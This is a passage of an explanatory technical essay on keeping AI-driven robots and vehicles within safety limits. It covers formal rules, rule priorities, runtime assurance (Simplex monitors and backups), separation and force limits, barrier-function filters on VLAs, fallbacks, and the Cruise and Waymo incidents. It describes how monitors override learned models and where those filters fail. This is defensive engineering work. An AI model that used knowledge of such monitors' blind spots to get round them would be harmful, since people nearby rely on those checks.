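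The rule also has a flaw. If a worker steps out from behind a rack 1.5 metres away, a robot at full speed needs about 0.7 seconds to slow to 0.5 m/s, even if it reacts at once, so it can't avoid a violation. The writer can allow a second of grace by asking only that the condition held at some moment in the last second:

$$G\,F_{[0,\,1\,\text{s}]}\,(d \geq 2 \ \text{or} \ v \leq 0.5)$$

A robot that slows down for an instant every second and then speeds up again would satisfy this version too. The rule needs another clause that forbids the robot from accelerating while somebody is within 2 metres.

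Mensah and Kress-Gazit had to revise a rule in a similar way. They used simulated robot arms to test two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on turning on a stove and putting a pot on it. The VLAs succeeded in 49 and 50 of 50 attempts. The researchers then added a rule that no contact force may reach 140 newtons, a limit from a specification for robots that work beside people. Of the successful attempts, 42 and 47 broke this rule, in every case while a finger was pressing the stove's button. Many of these violations were brief peaks in force, so the researchers wrote a second rule, which allowed forces of up to 280 newtons if they fell below 140 again within half a second. Under the second rule, only 15 and 12 runs failed.

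The arms behaved identically under both rules, so the change in wording alone reduced the count from 89 violations to 27. The second rule probably describes harmful force better, but we can't learn much from either about danger to people, because a limit meant for human contact was applied to a button.

Scores can also show when a pass or fail means little. In another of Mensah and Kress-Gazit's tests, a robot had to put a packet of pudding in a basket. One attempt passed by 0.056 millimetres and another failed by 14.9 millimetres, though the two results looked much the same. The result can also depend on when it is checked. In a task with two mugs, the standard test counted 47 attempts as successes, but when they let the robot continue for another second, the mugs stayed correctly placed the whole time in only 16 of those attempts.

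Testing robots against rules of this kind reveals problems that success rates hide. On one set of simulated tasks in *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), eighteen robot models completed 94.7% of tasks on average but scored 68.3% for safety. A robot can also use such formulas while it works. In *STeP*, Torshizi, Singh and colleagues (2026) have a vision-language model write its instructions in signal temporal logic, so that software can monitor each step and request a new plan if the robot breaks a condition. Their system completed the task safely in 80% of 49 combinations of task and constraint. The warehouse robot's planner could then send the arm the instruction "carry the bin to packing" with its speed and distance limits attached.

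### When two exact rules conflict

Exact rules can still conflict, as in Li and colleagues' double yellow line example, and building the hierarchy of principles they call for requires a method. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the method used at the self-driving company nuTonomy. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score, with zero for full compliance. The score for a speed limit might be the number of seconds spent above it, so that a car that has to break the limit does so as briefly as possible.

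Suppose an obstacle appears too close for the car to stop. The scores are invented:

| Option | Rule 1: no collision (speed at impact) | Rule 2: stay behind the solid line (time across it) |
|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 6 m/s | 0 s |
| Swerve briefly across the line | 0 m/s | 1.5 s |
| Swerve and return late | 0 m/s | 4 s |

The planner compares the options on rule 1, which eliminates braking in lane. It then uses rule 2 to choose between the two swerves, and the car crosses the line briefly. Adding up weighted penalties could give a different result. At one point per m/s of impact speed and five points per second across the line, braking in lane gets 6 points and the short swerve 7.5, so the car would brake in lane and crash.

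A drawback of a strict order is that the smallest difference on a high rule outweighs any difference on the rules below it. If the warehouse robot's top rule were to maximise its distance from people, the robot would drive round the whole building to gain a centimetre. The usual solution is to give the rule a threshold. Censi and colleagues score clearance from a parked car as the amount by which it falls short of a set distance, so clearance beyond that distance does not change the score.

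In one test by Censi and colleagues, the order of the rules determined which vehicle the car would hit. Two vehicles seemed to appear about 12 metres ahead of a car doing 9.5 m/s, one in each lane, and the car could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to brake and so reduced the speed of impact. When collisions for which the car would be at fault ranked above collisions caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was coming the wrong way. The second order protects the car's owner from liability but makes the crash harder. Censi and colleagues argue that national or global rules should settle such choices after an informed public debate, rather than leaving them to engineers.

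At the time, nuTonomy's production rulebooks had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

### Duties with exceptions

Many workplace rules depend on what has happened before. The robot must stay out of aisle 12 during stocktaking unless the supervisor has approved the trip. If it finds itself inside without approval, it has to leave. Defeasible deontic logic is designed for such cases. "Deontic" means concerned with duties and permissions, and a "defeasible" rule is one that a stronger rule can override. The aisle rule could look like this, with $O$ for a duty and $P$ for a permission:

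$$r_1:\ \text{closed} \Rightarrow_O \text{not inside} \otimes \text{leave}$$

$$r_2:\ \text{approved} \Rightarrow_P \text{inside}, \qquad r_2 > r_1$$

The sign $\otimes$ introduces a substitute duty, which applies once the robot breaks the first duty. The last expression gives the supervisor's approval priority over the ban.

Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues applied this logic to a robot's predicted actions in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026). Cognizant, the technology company whose AI laboratory led the work, calls the system the Legislated Planner in *Can We Build the Law Into How Robots Act?* (2026). The planner proposes movements, and a learned world model predicts the result of each. Small programs called probes then extract the relevant facts from the prediction, such as where an object will end up. If the logic classifies the result as illegal, the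 planner discards the movement. The process repeats after each movement.

In the test, a simulated robot arm pushed a cube across a grid of nine cells to the opposite side. The centre cell was off limits at first. When a sign was yellow, the robot had to take the cube to a checkpoint first. If the robot had kept the rules until then, the sign turned green and the cube could pass through the centre. If the cube had already been through the centre, the sign turned red and the robot had to stop. Each version of the planner made 400 attempts.

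The Legislated Planner kept the cube out of illegal cells in 64.7% of attempts, 5.9 times as often as the same planner without laws. When it had the chance to enter the centre, it did so 7.4% of the time while the cell was forbidden and 53.5% of the time once the sign was green and entry was allowed. But it brought the cube to its goal in only 66.2% of attempts, compared with 99.8% without laws, largely because a violation turned the sign red and ended the job. Another version, which weighed a penalty for violations against progress, reached the goal in 95.8% of attempts but broke the rule about the centre more often, so the choice between strict and weighted rules matters here too.

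One of two difficulties Waldner and colleagues identify is that the logic may receive false information. Predictions of the cube's position were off by 3.1 centimetres on average, about a quarter of a cell, and the worst 1% were off by 19 centimetres or more, over a whole cell. The planner imposed the duty to leave the centre 129 times, and in 68 of those cases the cube was not in the centre. With perfect information, compliance rose to 93%. Without better perception, adding a 4-centimetre margin around the cube raised it to 88.7%. The margin allows for errors in the predicted position, just as the warehouse robot's light threshold allows for an inaccurate meter.

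The other difficulty is that "keep out of the centre cell" can be translated faithfully into several exact rules. It could apply to the cube's midpoint or to the whole cube, and to its entire path or only to where it comes to rest. The researchers scored the same 400 attempts under each version. Compliance was 65.5% for the whole cube along its entire path and 97.8% for the midpoint at rest, and a company could truthfully advertise either figure.

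These results come from one simple simulated task. The planner took 12.5 seconds for each movement, and the warehouse robot would travel almost 19 metres in that time. The legal reasoning accounted for only 0.017 seconds per decision, so a faster planner could make the method practical. Both difficulties would remain, and the one about perception would probably get worse in a real building.

### What "reasonable" leaves out

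With an exact rule, two testers with the same log reach the same verdict, and a program can check thousands of hours of driving. People can then argue about whether 4 m/s² is the right figure for gentle braking, which is more productive than arguing about whether a car was careful. But no experiment can determine how much delay a slightly lower risk is worth. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), an attempt to put RSS into deontic logic, calls the difference between assertive and aggressive driving "fundamentally *social*" because it depends on what a society accepts.

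"Reasonable" is especially hard to translate into a formula. A court interprets it after an accident, when it can consider anything that turned out to matter, but the writer of a formula has to choose the relevant quantities beforehand. The robot's rule uses only distance and speed, so it treats a worker who is watching the robot the same as one who is on a ladder wearing ear protectors, although most people would expect more care around the second worker. The writer could add terms for ladders and ear protectors, but the list would never be complete. Principles in ordinary language are still needed for whatever the formula omits.

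The people who set a number should record why they chose it and exactly what it measures. Waldner and colleagues similarly recommend supplying each law with the physical interpretation its drafters had in mind. Even "within 2 metres of a person" needs to specify which part of the robot the distance is measured from. If the robot holds a bin 40 centimetres in front of its chassis and measures from the chassis, the bin can come within 1.6 metres of a worker before the speed limit applies.

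## How are limits enforced if the AI model errs?

A model can break an exact rule as easily as a vague one, so engineers put a much simpler component between the model and the motors and let it override the model's commands. They can test this component thoroughly, and sometimes prove it correct, because it does very little.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016, when a student F-16 pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio. An automatic system, installed on these jets less than two years earlier, calculated that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare. Its response did not depend on why the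 jet was diving, so it would have intervened in the same way if a neural network had been flying.

Hobbs and colleagues call this approach runtime assurance. Its main advantage is that the proof of safety covers only the simple component, so the proof gets no harder when the main controller becomes more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat it when that controller changes. The warehouse robot's integrator could install a new VLA without proving the emergency stop again. The new model would still need testing, because a robot that constantly needs overriding does little useful work.

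### Monitor, switch, backup and return

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about twenty years earlier. It combines an advanced controller, which does the job, with a simple backup controller. One cycle works like this:

1. A monitor reads the machine's state, such as its speed and its distance from the nearest obstacle.
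2. A switching condition compares this state with a boundary. If the machine is safely inside, the model's command goes to the motors unchanged.
3. If the command could take the machine over the boundary, the backup controller takes charge. The warehouse robot's backup only has to brake.
4. The model gets control back once a release condition holds.

The hard part is placing the boundary. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time. The switch therefore has to happen while the backup can still succeed. For a robot at distance $d$ from a rack, with braking deceleration $b$, this means keeping its speed at or below

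$$v = \sqrt{2bd}$$

Suppose the example robot can brake at 3 m/s² in an emergency, twice the rate assumed earlier for a routine stop. It needs 0.375 metres to stop from its full speed of 1.5 m/s, so it is certain to crash if it is still moving at that speed 0.3 metres from the rack.

The boundary also needs a margin, because the monitor checks only at intervals. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method, shrinking the recoverable region by the most the state can change in one time step. If the monitor runs 50 times a second, the robot can move 3 centimetres between checks, so the switch has to happen at least 3 centimetres earlier.

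Returning control to the VLA can go wrong too. An unlatched system returns control as soon as the state is safe. If the VLA is still commanding the robot to drive into the rack, the robot will brake and lurch forward repeatedly. A latched system waits for a further condition, such as two seconds with a clear path or a worker pressing a button.

The backup and the switch must be trustworthy because nothing checks them. *Certified Control* (2021) includes in its trusted base both the safety controller and the arbiter that lets it veto the main controller. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) reduces this burden by replacing advance proof of the backup with checks during operation. In one case study, neural networks occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the architecture still provably prevented collisions within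 groups of F-16s.

The standards body ASTM International published F3269, its standard practice for runtime assurance in aviation, in 2017. The first version covered drones with complex functions, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft in general. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex for machines that run on large learned models, because realistic learned systems cannot yet be completely verified.

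### How far from a person?

A rack stays where it is, but a worker may walk towards the robot while it brakes. The method called speed and separation monitoring allows for this by requiring the robot to stop before the two can touch. Its formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people:

$$S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

$S$ is the smallest distance at which the robot may still move at its present speed. *Safe physical HRI* (Svarny, Tesar and colleagues, 2019) defines the terms. The values below are for the example robot at full speed, which reacts in 0.1 seconds and then brakes at 3 m/s² for 0.5 seconds.

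| Term | What it covers | Example robot |
|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | Distance the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 m |
| $S_r$ | Distance the robot travels before it starts to brake | 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 m |
| $S_s$ | Distance the robot travels while braking | 1.5² / (2 × 3) = 0.375 m |
| $C$ | How far a body part can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor registers it | Together 0.2 m |
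| $Z_d$ | Error in the person's measured position | |
| $Z_r$ | Error in the robot's own position | |
| $S$ | Separation required | about 1.7 m |

The person's movement accounts for more than half of the required distance. The specification assumes people move at 1.6 metres per second if nothing measures their speed, but a worker running at 3 metres per second would need about 2.5 metres. Better brakes reduce both how far the robot travels and how long the worker has to approach. With routine braking at 1.5 m/s², the required distance grows to nearly 2.9 metres.

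The monitor can also use the formula in reverse. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) derives the highest safe speed from the current distance, which gives these limits for the example robot:

| Distance to the person | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 1.7 m | 1.5 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.3 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.8 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.36 m | 0 |

These figures can be used to check the earlier rule that the robot should drive at no more than 0.5 metres per second within 2 metres of a person. If a worker walks straight at the robot and it starts to react at 2 metres, they are about 0.8 metres apart when it has slowed to 0.5 metres per second. The formula requires 0.72 metres at that speed, so the rule works with about 10 centimetres to spare. It would fail on a robot with weaker brakes. It also gives no protection where a worker can step out from behind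 a rack 1.5 metres away, so the robot has to slow to 1.3 metres per second before it reaches such places.

A machine that stops quickly can use much shorter distances. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates 0.236 metres, before allowances for sensing, for an arm that moves at up to 5 metres per second and reacts in 4 milliseconds. The calculation assumes that the arm stops within 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second, which looks optimistic because steady braking from that speed over the same time would take 25 centimetres.

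### Limits on force and pressure

Some jobs require a person and a robot to work within reach of each other. Power and force limiting permits contact there, as long as the force and pressure stay below limits set for each part of the body. These limits translate into a maximum speed. In the calculation by Svarny and colleagues, it is

$$v_{\max} = \frac{pA}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \mu = \left(\frac{1}{m_h} + \frac{1}{m_r}\right)^{-1}$$

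where $p$ is the pressure limit, $A$ the contact area, $k$ the stiffness of the body part, and $m_h$ and $m_r$ the effective masses of the body part and the robot. For a light industrial arm striking somebody's chest over one square centimetre, the result was 0.50 metres per second, and they ran the arm at 0.42. They also made it stop near the operator's head, because the specification does not permit a moving robot to touch the head.

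In a mock pick-and-place task, the arm worked fastest under the rules when it moved at full speed until a person came close, then slowed to the speed limit for contact and stopped only for the person's head. This required a camera that could locate individual body parts, and no such camera had a safety rating at the time.

The example robot has to stop before it touches anyone, because it can't rely on contact limits. If it weighs 160 kg with its load and a hard corner hits somebody's chest, the same formula gives a speed limit of about 0.27 metres per second, roughly half of what the 2-metre rule permits. A kneeling worker's head is also at about the height of a carried bin.

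These methods moved into the main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, when ISO revised it in February 2025. *The Qualification Doesn't Transfer* (Reichwein, 2026) reports that Part 2 now contains most of ISO/TS 15066 as requirements. The revision also drops the term "collaborative robot" and treats collaboration as a property of the application. The change makes sense because an arm that is harmless with a padded gripper can be dangerous with a knife.

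Models such as Gemini Robotics 2 can move to a new robot body within hours. Reichwein, who runs a company in this field, sees a conflict with safety qualification, because a different gripper changes the force limits and the integrator then has to qualify the machine again. He is right that safety evidence does not transfer with the model. But if the limits are in a separate component, the integrator can recalculate them for the new body without retraining anything, so most of the extra work is testing the hardware. Legged robots are a harder case because ISO 10218 assumes a machine that stands stably without power, and the standard for robots that have to balance was still a working draft in July 2026.

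### The smallest correction

A full stop is often unnecessary. If a robot arm is about to brush against a bottle, moving it slightly to one side may be enough. Software can calculate this correction using a control barrier function.

The designer chooses a function $h(x)$ of the machine's state $x$ that is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the boundary. The safe set is all states with $h(x) \geq 0$. The machine may approach the boundary, but it has to approach more slowly as it gets closer:

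$$\dot h(x) \geq -\alpha(h(x))$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. Therefore, $h$ cannot fall any further at the boundary. If the machine starts in the safe set and always meets this condition, it never leaves the set.

Suppose the example robot must stay at least 0.3 metres from a rack. Then $h$ is its distance from the rack minus 0.3 metres, and $h$ falls at the robot's forward speed, $v$. With $\alpha(h) = 2h$, the condition becomes $v \leq 2h$. When $h$ is 1 metre, the limit is 2 metres per second, which is above the robot's top speed, so the model's command goes through unchanged. When $h$ is 0.5 metres, the limit is 1 metre per second, and when $h$ is 0.1 metres, it is 0.2 metres per second.

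The factor of 2 depends on the brakes. A robot that follows this limit from full speed has to slow down at 2 × 1.5 = 3 m/s², which is its maximum braking rate. A factor of 4 would let it drive fast for longer but then require 6 m/s², so the robot would exceed the limit.

When several movements satisfy the condition, the software picks the one closest to the model's command $u_{\text{model}}$:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{model}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x) \geq -\alpha(h(x))$$

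A safety filter is software that corrects commands. For example, if an arm is moving diagonally towards a bottle, the filter may remove only the part of the motion that points at the bottle, so the arm slides past.

### Safety filters on VLAs

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds such a filter, called AEGIS, to the VLA π0.5. A vision-language model takes the instruction and an image of the scene and identifies the most dangerous obstacle. A detector locates the obstacle in the image, and depth data give its position and shape. The software encloses the obstacle and the robot's gripper in ellipsoids and uses the gap between them as $h$. The researchers tested AEGIS on 1,600 simulated attempts at tasks with an obstacle near the target or in the robot's path.

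*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extended the method with five ellipsoids that also cover the wrist and forearm, and with software that tracks the obstacle as it moves. The test used six motion patterns, including one in which the obstacle stayed still.

| | Hu and colleagues, no filter | With filter | Agarwal, no filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
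| Attempts with a collision | 82.9% | 31.1% | 65.6% | 27.3% |
| Tasks completed | 57.8% | 67.5% | 62.9% | 61.4% |

Agarwal also ran AEGIS from its public code on the original stationary obstacles, with a different model to name them, and found collisions in 30.8% of attempts. This is good evidence that the improvement is real. In both tests, a collision means the obstacle moved more than a millimetre, so many were slight. Agarwal's filter cut the share of attempts in which the robot touched the obstacle from 53.9% to 13.2%. A small physical arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 attempts with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

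A filter can also help the robot finish its task. Without AEGIS, the arm often knocked over obstacles, which then hid the object it was looking for. On the longest tasks, however, AEGIS lowered the completion rate from 54.3% to 46.3%.

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will never hit the obstacle if the software identifies the right obstacle and encloses it completely. Collisions still occurred in almost a third of attempts. The researchers attribute most of these to errors in identifying or enclosing the obstacle, and some to parts of the arm that the filter did not cover. Agarwal's results suggest that better perception would solve only part of the problem. In one condition, giving the filter the obstacle's exact shape and motion reduced collisions only from 22.4% to 18.4%. The filter still had to approximate how the arm's links would move, and it left the elbow and upper arm unguarded.

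Agarwal also reports that if no correction satisfies every constraint, the software carries out the model's original command. That may be acceptable in an experiment with a sugar cube and a cup, but in a workplace the robot should go to its fallback instead.

These filters also depend on a learned model to choose what to avoid. In 6 of 624 attempts in one of Agarwal's tests, the vision-language model gave a wrong but plausible name, and the filter guarded a different object. Reichwein argues that the component that can block an action "must not interpret", since otherwise it is only a second opinion. By that standard, neither filter is a safety envelope. A safety envelope must also be far more reliable. Performance level d under ISO 13849, a common requirement for a robot's protective stop, means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A filter, like the model's own stop, can therefore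 only supplement a safety-rated scanner and brake.

Filters can also push a robot into positions that its VLA never encountered in training. With the wrist and forearm guarded against stationary obstacles, the share of attempts in which Agarwal's robot avoided the obstacle but failed the task rose from 1.5% to 21.9%. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, addressed this by changing the training data. People gave the same number of demonstrations but showed the robot several paths to the same goal, such as curved ones and ones shifted to the left or right, instead of repeating one path. On a real arm with a filter, the share of attempts that were both safe and successful rose from 0% to 90% in the best case. This suggests that developers should account for a VLA's filter when training it.

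*LIBERO-Safety* (2026) instead filters a whole stretch of planned movement at once, which let a real robot go around a bottle and still finish its task.

### Four checks before an action

Barrier functions and separation formulas take the measured distance as correct. In a review of research on authorizing robots' actions, Barak Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, argues that software should check four things before a proposed action reaches the motors:

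- Is the machine's estimate of its surroundings reliable enough for this action?
- Can the machine physically carry out the action within its limits?
- Do the task and the rules of the site permit it?
- Could somebody reconstruct the decision afterwards?

The software then authorizes the action, modifies it, blocks it, switches to a fallback or refers it to a person.

The review's main example is a mobile robot told to drive to a pallet. At 1.2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking at 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 metres, it needs 0.95 metres to stop. Something blocks its view, so it can be sure of only 0.8 metres of clear floor, but its outdated map shows an open aisle. A check on the instruction finds nothing harmful about fetching a pallet, and the motor controller accepts the speed because it relies on the map. Only the reliability check would stop the robot. Or calls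 this kind of error a silent failure, because every program keeps running normally while the robot acts on false information. The 0.95-metre stopping distance applies only to a stationary obstacle, and a worker walking towards the robot would add 1.6 metres.

A cautious way to handle uncertainty is to require that the action be safe in every situation the robot might be in:

$$\max_{s \in U} c(a, s) \leq 0$$

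$U$ is the set of situations that fit the evidence, and $c(a, s)$ is positive if action $a$ would break a limit in situation $s$. When a lens gets dirty, $U$ should grow until only slow movement or stopping passes the test. But a robot that fails to detect the dirt will use too small a $U$ and accept actions that should fail.

The four checks cover more than a barrier function can, and the one on site rules would catch a trip into closed aisle 12, but the review does not test a system that has all four. Some of the checks may need a learned model, for example to judge what an instruction means. The arrangement proposed earlier for written principles also works for checks that require interpretation. They may refuse an action that the safety envelope would accept, but they may never relax the envelope.

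### Meaning, sensors and margins

A safety envelope restricts how the robot moves, whatever it is carrying. If a cleaner asks for descaler, the robot can hand over bleach while obeying every limit on speed, distance and force. Engineers can prevent some dangers of this kind by restricting where an object may go. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) mentions a barrier filter by Brunke and colleagues for semantic constraints, which depend on what objects are. One such constraint keeps a cup of water out of the space above a laptop. The bleach has no forbidden location, so the robot needs a different check, such as comparing the bottle's barcode with the order.

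The envelope also depends on its sensors. A scanner mounted near the floor sweeps a flat plane, so it can miss a bin that the arm holds at shoulder height or a person leaning out from a ladder. A carried bin can stick out by 40 centimetres, which raises the required distance from 1.7 metres to 2.1.

Wider margins slow the work. A robot that slows to 0.5 metres per second for 2 metres on either side of each worker takes 8 seconds to cover a stretch that would take 2.7 seconds at full speed. With thirty such encounters an hour, it loses about 160 seconds, or over 4% of its working time, and doubling the margin doubles the loss. This gives people with production targets a reason to shrink the margin, as in Shariff's example of a shop floor where someone quietly changed a robot's certified safety settings. The integrator should lock these settings and give access only to someone whose job does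 not depend on how many bins the robot moves.

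## What should the machine do when it reaches a limit?

A safety envelope can stop the example robot, but that leaves it standing in an aisle with a bin in its gripper. The fallback in its specification must define what happens next. Designers can choose among four kinds of fallback, and they must write down the same four details for each.

| Fallback | Trigger | Time allowed | Default if no answer comes | Who may restart |
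|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over to a person on the spot | A limit the machine can see coming | Enough for a slow person to take control | Stop | The person who was asked to take over |
| Ask a remote person | A doubtful choice that can wait | Until waiting becomes a hazard itself | A cautious action chosen beforehand | The remote person, for that decision only |
| Continue in a reduced mode | Loss of a part the machine can do without | A fixed distance, time or job | Stop | A technician, or the machine if the cause has gone |
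| Go to a minimal risk condition | None of the above is possible | None | Stay there | A named person, after an inspection |

Designers often chain these responses, so that a machine asks a person what to do, waits for an answer, and stops if none comes. This default is easy to forget because it only matters when the person doesn't respond.

### Ten seconds to take the wheel

UN Regulation No. 157 contains the best-known handover rule. It covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 system that drives a car along a motorway while the driver does something else. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation, which took effect in January 2021. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, an amendment in force since January 2023 allows speeds of up to 130 km/h. The handover works like this:

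1. The car issues a transition demand, a warning that tells the driver to take over. If it can foresee the reason, such as the end of the motorway, it must give the warning early enough to stop in time if the driver doesn't respond.
2. It keeps driving in the meantime and makes the warning more insistent after four seconds at the latest.
3. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car starts to bring itself to a stop, but no earlier than ten seconds after the first warning. It switches on its hazard lights and normally brakes at no more than 4 m/s². After a severe fault it may start at once.
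4. Once stopped, it stays where it is until the driver moves it. The driver has to switch the car off and on again before using the system.

At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 metres braking to a stop at 4 m/s². It must therefore recognise a foreseeable limit more than half a kilometre ahead.

Ten seconds is enough for most drivers to take over, but not all. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured takeover times for 26 people in a driving simulator at 113 km/h in non-emergency conditions. Drivers who had been watching the road took between 2.0 and 25.8 seconds, with a median of 4.6. For drivers who had been reading, the median was 6.1 seconds and the slowest took 21. In a 2019 review of 129 studies, Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they were holding a device such as a phone.

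A driver with both hands on the wheel may not be in full control. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking back control. The UN rule is still sound because the car can stop safely without the driver. Uber's test car in Tempe had no default safe stop during the second in which it held back hard braking.

### When stopping is dangerous

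Stopping in the lane is a poor outcome for a car on a motorway, though usually better than driving on without a working system. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the risk in a minimal risk condition doesn't have to be objectively minimal.

The electrical safety standard IEC 60204-1 defines three ways to stop a machine, called stop categories. Category 0 cuts the power immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power. Category 2 also makes a controlled stop but leaves the power on. All three work for the warehouse robot, which stands on wheels and can have brakes that engage when the power fails, but not all of them work for machines that need power to stay safe.

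A drone that loses power at 50 metres hits the ground about three seconds later at roughly 31 metres per second, ignoring air resistance. A drone that still has power can hover, land or fly home, but hovering doesn't help when the battery is failing, and flying home requires navigation. Its fallback therefore has to depend on which part has failed.

A surgical robot may be holding a blood vessel closed when a fault occurs. Letting go could cause bleeding, and pulling back could tear tissue. The robot should usually freeze with its instruments in place until the surgical team can release the grip by hand and continue without it. The robot's specification has to require someone in the room who is trained to do that.

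A humanoid robot can fall over when its power is cut, so a worker who hits the emergency stop to protect a colleague could bring the machine down on that colleague. If a rigid robot 1.7 metres tall topples from standing, its head reaches the floor at about 7 metres per second. The robot could kneel or sit before it cuts the power, but this takes time and relies on the balance software, which may be the part that failed. Until designers can show that the controlled descent works after any single fault, people have to stay out of the area the robot could fall into. For this robot, that adds up to 1.7 metres to the separation distance.

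The planned standard for these machines is ISO 25785-1, on industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability. Reichwein reported that it was still a working draft in July 2026, which means that experts were still writing the text and national standards bodies had yet to vote on it. For now, a company that deploys a humanoid has to define a safe state itself and justify it in its risk assessment.

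### A car that pulled over

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car in the next lane. The car, operated by General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary Cruise, struck her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), ran over her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

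The engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash for Cruise, which filed the report with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). Exponent traced the second movement to a choice between two fallbacks. The car would have made an emergency stop and stayed put after a frontal collision of this kind, but after a side collision it would pull over to the outermost lane. The laser scanners used to locate the impact had only the pedestrian's raised leg in view, so the software wrongly placed her at the side of the car. The car was already in the outermost lane, but because of an error in its map, it tried to move further over.

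Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The car did what its designers had specified for a side collision. Cruise also had a table of five degraded states, which ranked faults by how well the car could still drive. With a harmless fault, the car could finish its shift, and with a more serious one it would return to the depot under tighter limits. In the third and fourth states it would stop somewhere safer, and after a total loss of the main driving system it would stop in its lane. The table is a good model for reduced modes, but it covers faults in the car, and the car had none when it hit the pedestrian. The car did not enter a degraded state until 5.8 seconds after the impact, because one wheel was turning differently from the others. Entering that state made the car stop. Koopman notes that it could otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

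The crash showed that Cruise was wrong to make the choice of fallback depend on where the person was, because the sensors were least able to detect this at that moment. Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should locate everyone nearby, including anyone underneath it, before it moves. He also thinks a brief wait for remote staff would have been justified. They connected within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over. The specification should have required their approval before the car moved again. Koopman suspects that criticism of stranded robotaxis blocking traffic influenced the design. He offers no direct evidence for this, but companies do face that pressure.

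Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers the software in 950 cars and states that an update would have kept the car stationary. The company estimated that the defect could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, 1,000 cars each driving 50,000 miles a year would have from one such collision every two years to five a year.

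Staying still can also be wrong, for example on a railway crossing. Such places need their own exceptions, which an accurate map can supply.

### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

On December 20, 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the cut affected 130,000 customers at one point, and describes videos of driverless Waymo cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing. A resident told Fortune (2025) that five of the cars were crowding the junction outside his home.

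The cars' rule was to treat dark signals as four-way stops, where drivers stop and take turns, but a car sometimes also requested confirmation from a remote worker. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, while a spike in requests created a backlog. Some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

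A queue of this kind grows quickly. If $\lambda$ requests arrive per minute and the staff can answer $\mu$, a request that arrives after $t$ minutes has to wait

$$w = \frac{(\lambda - \mu)\,t}{\mu}$$

minutes, as long as $\lambda$ is larger than $\mu$. Suppose ten remote workers answer one request every 15 seconds each, or 40 a minute in total. On a normal day 10 requests a minute arrive and almost nobody waits. If an outage raises this to 60, the backlog after half an hour is 600 requests, and the next car waits 15 minutes. An average day is a poor guide to staffing because a single cause can make the whole fleet ask at once.

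The weakness was in the lines on time allowed and default. Waymo doesn't disclose how many requests its cars made, how long they waited or what they were programmed to do while waiting, so outsiders can't tell whether there was a time limit or, if there was, whether it was too long. The company responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross more decisively. This reduces the number of requests, but a car still needs a rule for when an answer is late. At a dark signal, the rule could be to treat the junction as a four-way stop if it is clearly visible, and otherwise to pull over.

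Waymo also used a fallback for its whole fleet. It paused the service, had the cars park and brought them back to its depots in waves. A specification written for one machine can easily omit a fleet-wide fallback, which any deployer with twenty robots and one supervisor needs.

### Measuring when to ask

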